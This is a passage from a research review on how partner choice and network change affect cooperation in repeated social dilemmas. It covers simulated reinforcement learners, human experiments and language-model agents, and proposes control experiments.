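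The most important difference is probably that agents in a population have alternative partners. A defector in a pair gains nothing by leaving another defector, but in a population it may then find a cooperator to exploit. This gives it a reason to leave defectors even before it learns to cooperate. Leung and Turrini's agents learned to leave defectors first and to cooperate later, but the agents in Ueshima and colleagues' pairs could not learn to leave defectors first.

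Populations also contain more variety. In the policy-gradient model by Russell and colleagues, changing partners cannot make cooperation worthwhile without variety. Changing partners may help even when agents don't choose their new partners. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* compares 1,000 learners in 500 permanent pairs with 1,000 learners who got a random new partner after every learning step. Each encounter was a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 10,000 rounds on average, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and agents could respond to both players' last moves. Most permanent pairs ended close to mutual defection, with a payoff of about 1. When partners changed, the average payoff first fell and then rose to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

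Random matching led to defection in the experiments by Anastassacos and colleagues and in Russell and colleagues' study of agents who know nothing about newcomers. Agents in those experiments did not stay with the same partner for thousands of rounds, so they had far less opportunity to retaliate.

Three runs with 20 of Ueshima and colleagues' agents would separate the effect of alternatives from that of meeting different partners:

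1. The agents form ten permanent pairs, as in the original experiment.
2. They get a random new partner at the start of each episode, but during the episode they can only cut or restore the link to that partner.
3. An agent that loses its link spends one step alone, with a payoff of 0, and then gets a random new partner.

If cooperation appears in run 2, meeting different partners is enough to produce it. If it appears only in run 3, agents also need other partners they can switch to. Repeating run 3 with the same two networks shared by all 20 agents would keep those alternatives but remove lasting differences between agents. If cooperation then disappeared, those differences would be necessary too.

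The isolation payoff is another possible explanation. In the pair experiment, it equals the payoff for mutual defection, whereas in the populations of Anastassacos and colleagues and of Leung and Turrini, nobody has to sit out a round. An experimenter could repeat the pair experiment with isolation payoffs of −0.5 and 0.5. At −0.5, a defector is worse off when the other agent leaves, but a cooperator still prefers isolation to exploitation. At 0.5, two defectors are better off apart, and mutual cooperation is the only outcome that both agents prefer to isolation.

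The learning algorithms also differ. Ueshima and colleagues' agents learn partly from stored experience, some of it from when the other agent behaved differently, whereas Anastassacos and colleagues' agents discard their experience after every episode. Ueshima and colleagues suggest comparing their algorithm with one that learns only from current behaviour. The clearest test would be to train both kinds of learner in pairs and in populations. The payoffs would have to be the same throughout, because b is 2c in the pair experiment and 3c in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment.

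The runs should also be long enough for cooperation to stabilise. When Russell and colleagues' agents knew nothing about newcomers, this took about ten times as many rounds as Ueshima and colleagues used in each run.

### Controls for a relinking experiment

Comparing agents who can relink with agents who cannot is a good start, but it leaves open several explanations for the cooperation. The following controls test them.

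| Control | How to run it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | Give agents as many links as they have at the end of a normal run, and never change them | Is having few partners enough? |
| Random rewiring at the same rate | Copy the number and timing of link changes from a normal run, but choose the links at random | Is a turnover of partners enough? |
| Frozen links | Stop all link changes after cooperation has emerged, and let agents keep learning | Does cooperation still depend on the threat of leaving? |
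| Equal numbers of games | Give each agent the same number of games in every condition | Did some agents simply get more practice? |
| Unequal starting populations | Start with few, half and many cooperators, and vary how much agents differ | Does the result depend on a favourable start? |

The fixed network should have about as many links as the relinked network it is compared with. In *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, agents who cannot relink keep all 99 neighbours, while agents who can relink end up with far fewer. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of choosing partners from the effect of having fewer partners.

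In one type of fixed network that Son and colleagues tested, mutual defection never exceeded 60% of games when agents were more than three steps apart on average. It exceeded 80% in many of the denser networks, where agents were less than 2.5 steps apart on average. Son and colleagues argue that partner selection also works by limiting the range of opponents an agent meets. If so, a fixed network with equally few partners should produce much of the same cooperation.

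Fixed partners also make it harder to escape retaliation. *Repeated games with partner choice* describes two opposing effects of letting players leave. A defector can escape punishment, but its partner can also escape the defector. On balance, letting players leave substantially increased cooperation in the paper's evolutionary simulations. A comparison with a fixed network measures only this net effect, so a small difference could mean that two large effects nearly cancel out.

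Random rewiring must match the normal run closely. Ueshima and colleagues' random linking left the agents unlinked three quarters of the time, much more often than most of their trained agents chose to be. A closer match would link the agents as often as a trained pair, but independently of their last moves.

Freezing the links tests different things depending on whether the agents are already trained. If trained agents keep cooperating after the freeze, retaliation may be enough to sustain cooperation, even if relinking was necessary to start it. If untrained agents learn to cooperate on the same frozen network, its shape alone may be enough to produce cooperation.

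Fan and colleagues kept the number of games per episode constant in *Co-Learning*, but this does not equalise the number per agent, because well-connected agents play more often. A study should therefore report both cooperation per game and the number of games each agent played.

A simulation study should also report how often agents cut links after cooperation and after defection, because agents can lose partners for reasons other than defection. In four experiments with 456 people, *Incidental ostracism emerges from simple learning mechanisms* found that chance differences in who picked whom early on predicted later exclusion better than free-riding did. A simple reinforcement-learning model could explain this pattern. Simulated learners may also develop habits of choosing partners based on early chance, and links lost by chance do not deter defection.

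### When changing partners spreads harm

The freedom to choose partners can also help harmful behaviour to spread. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, studied a game called the Prisoner's Delight, in which a spiteful agent pays a cost c to reduce its partner's payoff by h. (They write b for this harm.) A social agent does nothing to its partner. Two social agents get 1 each, and h and c add up to 1. With h = 0.8 and c = 0.2, the row player receives:

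| | Partner is social | Partner is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| Player is social | 1 | 0.2 |
| Player is spiteful | 0.8 | 0 |

Spite lowers a player's own payoff by 0.2 whatever the partner does, so it dies out in a large population with random partners. In Fulker and colleagues' model, every agent visits one other agent per round, and nobody can refuse a visitor. Agents learn whom to visit from the payoffs of their earlier visits. Occasionally, an agent compares its average payoff per game with that of another agent, usually one it often plays with, and copies the other agent's behaviour if the other agent earned more.

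Fulker and colleagues explain the spread of spite with a simpler version, in which agents always visit someone social. Suppose one agent in a population of 50 is spiteful. Nobody visits it, so its only game is with the social agent it visits, and it earns 0.8. Its victim plays two other games on average, both with social agents, and earns (1 + 1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.73 per game. This is less than 0.8, so the victim copies the spiteful agent.

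The other 48 social agents earn 1 per game, more than the spiteful agent, but the spiteful agent doesn't play them and compares itself only with its victim. Spite spreads because it hurts the victim, the only agent in a position to copy it. If everyone compared themselves with the whole population, spite would die out, because social agents average 0.99 overall.

On average, a single spiteful agent can start the spread if

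3h − c > 2

Since the harm h and the cost c add up to 1, the harm must be more than three times the cost. The condition becomes easier to meet as more agents turn spiteful. If they all do, everyone earns 0 instead of 1.

The full simulations mostly used 50 agents, half of them spiteful at the start, and ran for a million rounds. Fulker and colleagues did 200 runs for each setting. Every population became either all social or all spiteful. Populations became all spiteful when the harm from spite was large enough compared with the spiteful agent's own loss. Spite could also spread to the whole population from a single spiteful agent.

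The result depended on how agents compared payoffs and how quickly they forgot them. When agents compared total payoffs instead of averages, spite quickly died out, because social agents received more visits and so played more games. Fulker and colleagues report the opposite for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Spite could also take over only if agents forgot old payoffs fast enough to stop visiting partners who had turned spiteful. It could do so when past payoffs lost 1% of their weight per round, but not when they lost 0.1%.

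Only visitors learned from a visit, and Fulker and colleagues consider this rule essential. If hosts learned too, a spiteful agent's visits would also make its victim more likely to visit it in return. Letting hosts refuse visitors would probably protect them, but the model does not include this option.

An average for the whole population can hide this process. Fulker and colleagues measured how much more often agents met their own type than they would by chance. In the example with one spiteful agent, the average was about 0.01, while the standard condition for spite requires a value below −c/h, or −0.25. Social agents mostly met each other and the spiteful agent met only social agents, so the two patterns largely cancelled out. A study of partner change should therefore report separately whom each type meets.

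*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* reports a similar asymmetry in a laboratory experiment. People in relatively fixed networks picked up both cooperative and selfish behaviour from others, but people in more changeable networks picked up only selfish behaviour.

Fulker and colleagues' agents learn whom to visit from their own rewards but copy one another's behaviour. An agent that also learned its behaviour from its own rewards would find that being social earns 0.2 more in every game and attracts more visitors. Replacing the copying with individual learning would therefore probably stop spite from spreading, and this run would be easy to add.

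## Comparing the models with people and language-model agents

Experiments with people often make the same comparison as the previous section, between groups that can change partners and groups that cannot. The experimenters do not program the participants' learning or linking rules, so they cannot build cooperation into them. But participants already have long experience of choosing friends and colleagues, and may cooperate for reasons that the models leave out.

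### A slow network and a fast one

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) compared four kinds of network. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* reanalyses the data and describes the design in detail. Groups of about 20 people, recruited online, started with a fifth of all possible links, or about four partners each. In every round, each participant chose whether to pay 50 points per partner to give each partner 100. The same choice applied to all of a participant's partners. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so its expected length was five rounds.

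In one condition the links never changed, and in another the program reshuffled them at random every round. In the other two, the program picked some of the pairs after each round, 10% in one condition and 30% in the other. One member of each chosen pair learned what the other had just done and could make or break the link between them without the other's consent.

Cooperation declined over time on the fixed network, on the reshuffled network, and on the network where 10% of pairs could change their link each round. It stayed high when 30% of pairs could do so. People mostly broke links with defectors and formed links with cooperators.

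A rough calculation suggests why 10% was too slow. Suppose everyone else cooperates, always links to cooperators and never links to defectors. A participant with 3.8 partners who defects for one round saves 3.8 × 50 = 190 points. Each of the 19 others has a 5% chance of being the one who decides about a link with this participant. Each decision against the participant loses a partnership worth 50 points a round for an average of four more rounds, or 200 points. The expected loss is therefore 19 × 0.05 × 200 = 190 points, the same as the saving. Real people are less strict, and a lost link can form again, so the actual loss was probably smaller than the saving. At 30% the expected loss is 570 points, three times the saving, so the actual loss could be much smaller than this and still exceed the saving.

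About 80% of that loss comes from people who are not yet partners and decide against forming a link. The models of learning agents focus on partners who leave, but in this experiment defectors stood to lose more by failing to attract new partners. The calculation also implies that the deterrent weakens as more links form. Someone with 12 partners saves 600 points by defecting and, even at 30%, can lose only about 570.

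### How fast people need to change partners

Two other experiments found that slower change was enough. *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (Fehl, van der Post and Semmann, 2011) compared fixed and changing networks, with ten groups of ten people in each condition. Participants played 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end, and made a separate choice for each partner. Cooperation was significantly higher in the changing networks, where participants could end a relationship after a round and got a random new partner. Links between two cooperators lasted longest, and the more cooperative players ended up in clusters whose members were linked to one another, although nobody could see the shape of the network.

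In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) gave people much more control. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds, starting with five partners each. Players could choose whom to drop and whom to approach, and only new links needed the other player's consent. They could look up what every other player had done in up to five previous rounds. Depending on the condition, they could change partners after every round, after every third round or only after round 6, and could make one, three or five changes each time.

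When players could change partners every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, while it declined on fixed networks. Allowing a single change every three rounds was enough to increase cooperation significantly. More frequent opportunities increased it further, but by smaller and smaller amounts. With only one opportunity in the whole game, the effect was mostly too small to detect.

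The table shows that the number of link decisions alone cannot explain the different results. Its two payoff columns give what a cooperator earns per round from a cooperating partner and how much more it would earn by exploiting that partner.

| Experiment | Link decisions per player | Rounds | Payoff from mutual cooperation | Extra payoff from exploitation | Did changing partners help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
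| Rand and colleagues, 10% of pairs | About 1 per round | 5 expected | 50 points | 50 points | No |
| Rand and colleagues, 30% of pairs | About 3 per round | 5 expected | 50 points | 50 points | Yes |
| Fehl and colleagues | About 1 per round | 30 | €0.25 | €0.15 | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, slowest clear effect | 1 every 3 rounds | 12 | 4 points | 3 points | Yes |

Wang and colleagues attribute the stronger effect in their experiment to free choice of partners and to the consent rule. Two other differences in the table may also have contributed. Their game and Fehl and colleagues' game lasted longer than Rand and colleagues' game, so a good partner was worth more, and players gained less from exploitation relative to mutual cooperation. The experiments also differ in what players knew about one another. Because all these features vary at once, the three experiments do not establish a general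 critical speed, and the threshold between 10% and 30% is probably specific to Rand and colleagues' game.

Very fast changes in links may even reduce cooperation. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* reports that people cooperated most when links changed at an intermediate speed. People kept many links, including those with defectors, when links changed too slowly. When links changed too fast, defectors reconnected to cooperators faster than the cooperators could get away, and the cooperators began to defect. The same thing happens in Pacheco and colleagues' model if links form faster but break no faster. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a defector needed consent to reconnect, which may be why even 23 changes per round did not reduce cooperation.

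Wang and colleagues' sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because the same 108 people filled all the places in 94 games, playing about 21 times each on average. They randomised the order of conditions and allowed for experience and differences between people in the statistical analysis, but the results still describe practised players.

### People avoid defectors more than they leave them

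The simulated learners in the earlier sections typically learned to leave defectors and stay with cooperators. Wang and colleagues' human players rarely left anyone, and only 10% of their changes were deletions. Cooperators ended up with other cooperators mainly because they avoided new links with defectors, and because defectors seldom approached them. Cooperators accepted about 40% of the links that defectors proposed, and defectors were more than twice as likely to propose a link to another defector as to a cooperator. Santos and colleagues' model assumes that defectors look for cooperators, but Wang and colleagues' players lost a change if the other person refused, so they had a reason to ask people who would accept.

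The payoffs explain why players rarely deleted links. A cooperator lost 1 point per round to a defecting partner and gained 4 from a cooperating one. Because players could make only a limited number of changes, a cooperator gained more by adding a cooperating partner than by dropping a defecting one. Two linked defectors each earned 1 point and would have earned nothing without the link, so they had no reason to delete it. Players therefore added links as fast as they could, and in the fastest conditions almost everyone was linked to everyone else by round 4. When a few people then defected, the cooperators mostly responded by defecting too, and cooperation collapsed.

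Wang and colleagues then changed two payoffs so that a cooperator lost 5 points against a defector and two defectors lost 1 point each. This made dropping a defector worth more than adding a cooperator, and isolation better than mutual defection. The share of deletions rose to 22%. In seven of nine games, cooperation was above 90% in nine of the 12 rounds and lasted until close to the end.

With these payoffs, self-interested players who can foresee the end of the game are all predicted to defect and cut as many links as possible. Kianercy and Galstyan's learners would also stop playing once they had all learned to defect. People did cut links quickly, but only near the end, when defection was already spreading. Until then, the threat of separation seems to have supported cooperation. This fits the suggestion that Ueshima and colleagues' pairs of learners might cooperate if isolation left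 them worse off than cooperating but no worse off than defecting. However, Wang and colleagues changed both payoffs together, so the higher cooperation could come from the cooperators' greater readiness to leave, the defectors' dislike of one another, or both.

Freedom to move is not enough to sustain cooperation if people cannot choose their partners. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma on a grid with empty places they could move to. Mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, as people at the edges stopped tolerating defecting neighbours. On a grid, a defector can follow someone who moves away, and leaving one defector may also mean leaving several cooperators.

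### What people know about one another

The agents studied by Leung, Turrini and colleagues cooperated far more when they also knew how others had behaved in games with different partners. People seem to depend on this information much less.

Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018), in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, ran an experiment with 2,675 participants to separate the effect of reputation from that of changing partners. They placed people in clustered or random networks, which were either fixed or changeable, and varied how much participants knew about others' reputations. Reputation affected whom people chose as partners but not how much they cooperated, which depended only on whether they could change partners. Initial clustering predicted cooperation when links were fixed but not when people could change them.

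One likely reason for the difference is how players treat strangers. Learning agents usually first learn that they gain by exploiting strangers, so others need some way to recognise an exploiter in advance. Wang and colleagues report that 50–60% of people cooperate at the start of ordinary repeated games, before they know anything about one another. If most strangers cooperate, leaving a bad partner is useful even without information about the next one. In Russell, Leung and Turrini's model, by contrast, agents know nothing about newcomers. A new partner would probably defect in the first game, and many agents preferred to stay with their current partners.

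The experiments disagree on whether retaliation can replace the freedom to leave. According to Northwestern University's summary, the main part of *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* had 1,979 participants in 16 conditions. It found that people on fixed networks who could choose a separate action for each partner cooperated as much as people on changeable networks. Being able to retaliate against one defector without hurting anyone else apparently worked as well as being able to leave. But Fehl and colleagues' participants also chose separately for each partner, in both conditions, and still cooperated more when they could leave.

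Whether players choose one action for all partners or a separate action for each matters for people too. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, participants chose one action for all partners, so they could punish a defector only by ending the link or by defecting against everyone. Some of the benefit of changing partners in that experiment may exist only because participants could not defect against one partner alone.

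### Neither pure imitators nor slow learners

Rand and colleagues regard their results as confirming a set of evolutionary models, which predict that fast-changing links support cooperation. But the study's participants cannot have followed the usual copying rule, because they saw only their neighbours' actions and not their earnings.

From the same experiment, *Contagion of Cooperation* concludes that only defection spread between neighbours when 30% of pairs could change their link each round. Defectors were then fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did, possibly because they hoped to attract new partners. When links changed more slowly or not at all, cooperation spread too. The conclusion about the fastest condition needs some care, because over all rounds together, defectors with more cooperating neighbours were more likely to switch in every condition. The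 researchers had expected neighbours to matter less only in the early rounds, when many new links were forming. By round 5, the most common result of a chance to change a link was no change.

A defector who starts cooperating to attract partners is responding to the expected consequences of its own behaviour, as a reinforcement learner does. But people did not need thousands of rounds of defection before they cooperated. In most of Wang and colleagues' conditions, players who could change partners cooperated more than players who could not from the start, before any link had changed. They must have anticipated the effect of their behaviour, or remembered it from earlier games.

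People also anticipated the end of the game, and in the last few rounds cooperation fell to the level on fixed networks. If everyone had reasoned backwards from the last round, as described earlier for self-interested players, nobody would have cooperated at all. Because cooperation broke down only in those last few rounds, a model whose agents don't know when the game will end may describe most of such a game better than one whose agents reason perfectly.

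It is harder to establish whether self-interest was the motive. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* classified participants as prosocial or egoistic with a standard test, then placed them in groups of one type or in groups with equal numbers of both. The freedom to change partners raised cooperation only among the prosocial participants. In both mixed and uniform groups, they had more stable relationships and earned substantially more than the egoists.

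In the mixed groups, the people who cared least about others did not adopt the behaviour associated with higher earnings. These egoists may have needed more time to learn, as simulated agents do. Alternatively, prosocial participants may have gained more from cooperating than egoists would have, for instance because they chose their partners better. The first explanation is compatible with the models of self-interested learners. If the second is right, much of the cooperation in the human experiments comes from preferences that those models leave out.

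### A learning system that recommends links

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning in these experiments to arrange the network around human players. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a system on simulated groups to recommend which links people should make or break. They then tested it on 208 people in 13 groups who played a cooperation game for money. By the end of the game, 77.7% of people in these groups cooperated, compared with 42.8% on fixed networks.

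Earlier strategies for arranging such networks separated defectors from cooperators. This system learned to move defectors into small neighbourhoods where nearly everybody cooperated, and many of the defectors then began to cooperate.

That is the opposite of what the assortment condition implies. Placing a defector among cooperators raises its payoff, and if the others do not react, a self-interested learner will go on defecting. But people often copy their neighbours, so the same placement can lead a human defector to cooperate. The neighbourhood's small size may also have helped, since a defector with few partners has few people to exploit and each partner's reaction matters more. A rule that works for people may therefore fail for reinforcement learners, and vice versa.

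### Language models that choose their partners

Agents based on large language models do not closely resemble either the simulated learners or the people. Their parameters usually stay fixed during the game, so they do not learn by updating Q-values or a policy. They receive a text description of the game and recent moves, and reply with a choice. They can adjust to the other players only by using that text.

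Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, let groups of eight language-model agents play for 16 rounds. Each agent started with $1.00. A cooperator paid 5 cents for every partner, and each partner received 10 cents, so the benefit b was twice the cost c, as in Rand and colleagues' experiment. After each round, an agent considered either a random partner, which it could keep or remove, or a random non-partner, which it could add or skip. It based this choice on the other agent's last move. The agents did not know how many rounds there would be.

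The agents ran on four small, freely available models. Some groups used one model for all eight agents, and others used each model for two agents. The starting network either was highly clustered with a few random shortcuts (Watts–Strogatz), had a few well-connected hubs (Barabási–Albert), or had links placed at random (Erdős–Rényi). The table gives the cooperation rate in single-model groups, then in mixed groups.

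| Model | Clustered network | Network with hubs | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% / 94% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Llama 3 | 100% / 97% | 100% / 97% | 86% / 87% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% / 44% | 47% / 53% | 76% / 81% |
| Phi-3 | 32% / 28% | 40% / 31% | 43% / 37% |

The choice of model mattered far more than anything else in the table. Mistral's near-constant cooperation showed no sign of depending on partners' reactions. Mixing the models hardly changed the overall level of cooperation. On the clustered network, for example, the four single-model rates averaged 63%, and the mixed groups cooperated 66% of the time. Among more cooperative partners, Gemma 3 cooperated more than it did with copies of itself, and Phi-3 cooperated less.

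Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation in their Erdős–Rényi network to its random structure, but their networks also differed in how many links they had. In the mixed groups, agents started with an average of 6.25 partners in the clustered network, 3.5 in the network with hubs and 2.5 in the random network. Overall cooperation was 66%, 70% and 76%, respectively. Having fewer partners could explain this increase equally well, and may also be the explanation in Son and colleagues' experiments with learning agents.

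The budget rule also makes cooperation harder in dense networks, because an agent that cannot afford to pay for all its partners has to defect. A cooperator with six defecting partners loses 30 cents per round and can no longer pay after three rounds, while one with two defecting partners can cooperate for ten rounds. The rule may therefore have forced some of the defection on the clustered network.

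The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Cooperation was 65% with neutral instructions, 89% when agents were told to maximise their own wealth, and 93% when they were told to maximise the wealth of society. The second condition is the closest to the case of a self-interested agent. Agents in it may have seen cooperation as more profitable, perhaps because they expected defectors to lose partners. They may equally have associated a request to increase wealth with the exchange that creates more of it. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because agents could change partners in every condition.

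For the same reason, it cannot show that changing partners caused any of the cooperation. Fardnia and colleagues report that cooperative models tended to gain links and that Gemma 3 groups lost them. They do not separately report how often agents removed partners who had cooperated and partners who had defected, so it is unclear whether agents lost partners because they defected.

### Language models in the place of human participants

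In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people by repeating an earlier human experiment with a language-model agent in each participant's place. They kept the original networks, payoffs and procedure. A player received 7 when both players cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing when the other player defected. The instructions called the two actions "green" and "brown" to reduce the chance that a model would recognise the prisoner's dilemma and answer from memory.

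The players in this study could not choose their partners, because the human experiment was designed to test the theoretical prediction that uneven networks, in which some players have many more links than others, favour cooperation. The links either stayed fixed or followed a random sequence set in advance. People cooperated about equally on even and uneven networks, contrary to the prediction.

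Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first tried nine models on a lattice of 625 agents with four neighbours each, and cooperation levels differed widely between models. They chose a version of Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average was closest to the human one, so some agreement in the averages was to be expected. The table shows the mean cooperation rate, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

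| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed links | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven network, fixed links | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Lattice, reshuffled links | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, reshuffled links | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The agents' cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people, and was similar on the two fixed networks. Agents differed from one another much less than people did, except on the fixed uneven network. Even there, a model in which every player cooperates at random with the same probability came closer to the distribution of human cooperation rates than the language models did.

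The agents also responded to their neighbours differently than people did. Among people who had cooperated, the chance of cooperating again rose roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who cooperated. On the fixed lattice, the chance for agents that had cooperated differed from that for people by about 40 percentage points. After defecting, agents became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated, whereas people became more likely to. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some results closer to the human data but did not correct these responses.

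The agents' lack of variety may be the most important difference for models of partner choice. In Russell, Leung and Turrini's model, a threat to leave works only if some partners are better than others, and in long episodes b times the variance must exceed c. The human spread on the fixed lattice gives a variance of about 0.029, so b would have to be at least 35 times c. The agents' variance is about 0.005, so b would have to be about 210 times c. These figures are only illustrative, because the model assumes that players ignore what their partners did. Part of the measured spread is also chance, since each rate comes from a limited number of rounds. Still, copies of one language model could well have little reason to look for a better partner within their group.

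Information may also work differently when agents cannot change partners. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten identical agents, all running on one small open model, play six games for 20 rounds. The agents could not choose whom to play with. The experimenters varied how many of the others' past moves each agent could see, from none to all.

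In the public goods game, the group did best when agents saw only a summary of its last result and no individual moves. Agents tended to imitate the moves they could see, so free-riding spread. More information generally helped, or did no harm, in games where the individually attractive choice was also good for the group. When Ilami and Heydari kept the amount of information constant and varied who saw whom, the public goods group did worst with two tightly connected halves joined by a narrow bridge. Such clusters often protect cooperation in human and evolutionary models, but here they let free-riding take hold.

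Leung, Turrini and colleagues found that information had the opposite effect on agents who could choose their partners. Such agents can use a record of defection to avoid the defector, while agents without that choice can only retaliate or copy the defection. With partner choice, information could therefore help language-model agents too instead of hurting them, but this remains a guess because the two studies differ in so many other ways.

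### Which predictions these experiments test

Between them, the three language-model experiments test only a few of the predictions made by coevolutionary models.

| Prediction | Evidence from these language-model agents |
|---|---|
| Agents cooperate more if they can change partners | Untested: Fardnia and colleagues had no groups with fixed links |
| The speed of link changes matters | Untested: none of the experiments varied it |
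| Agents keep cooperators and leave defectors | Agents could do so, but Fardnia and colleagues do not report how often they did |
| Uneven fixed networks favour cooperation | Tested by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues: little difference |
| More information about past moves helps | Tested by Ilami and Heydari without partner choice: harmful in a public goods game |
| A higher isolation payoff changes whether agents cooperate or play at all | Untested |

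Repeating Fardnia and colleagues' experiment with frozen links, and again with links that change at random at the same rate as in the original, would settle the question in the first row. The repeat should tell each agent to maximise its own wealth, because an agent that cooperates whatever happens, as Mistral nearly did, gives no evidence about whether partner choice makes cooperation profitable. It should also use stronger models. The original four are small and well behind the leading systems of late 2026, and they differ so much that one model's results are little help in predicting another's.
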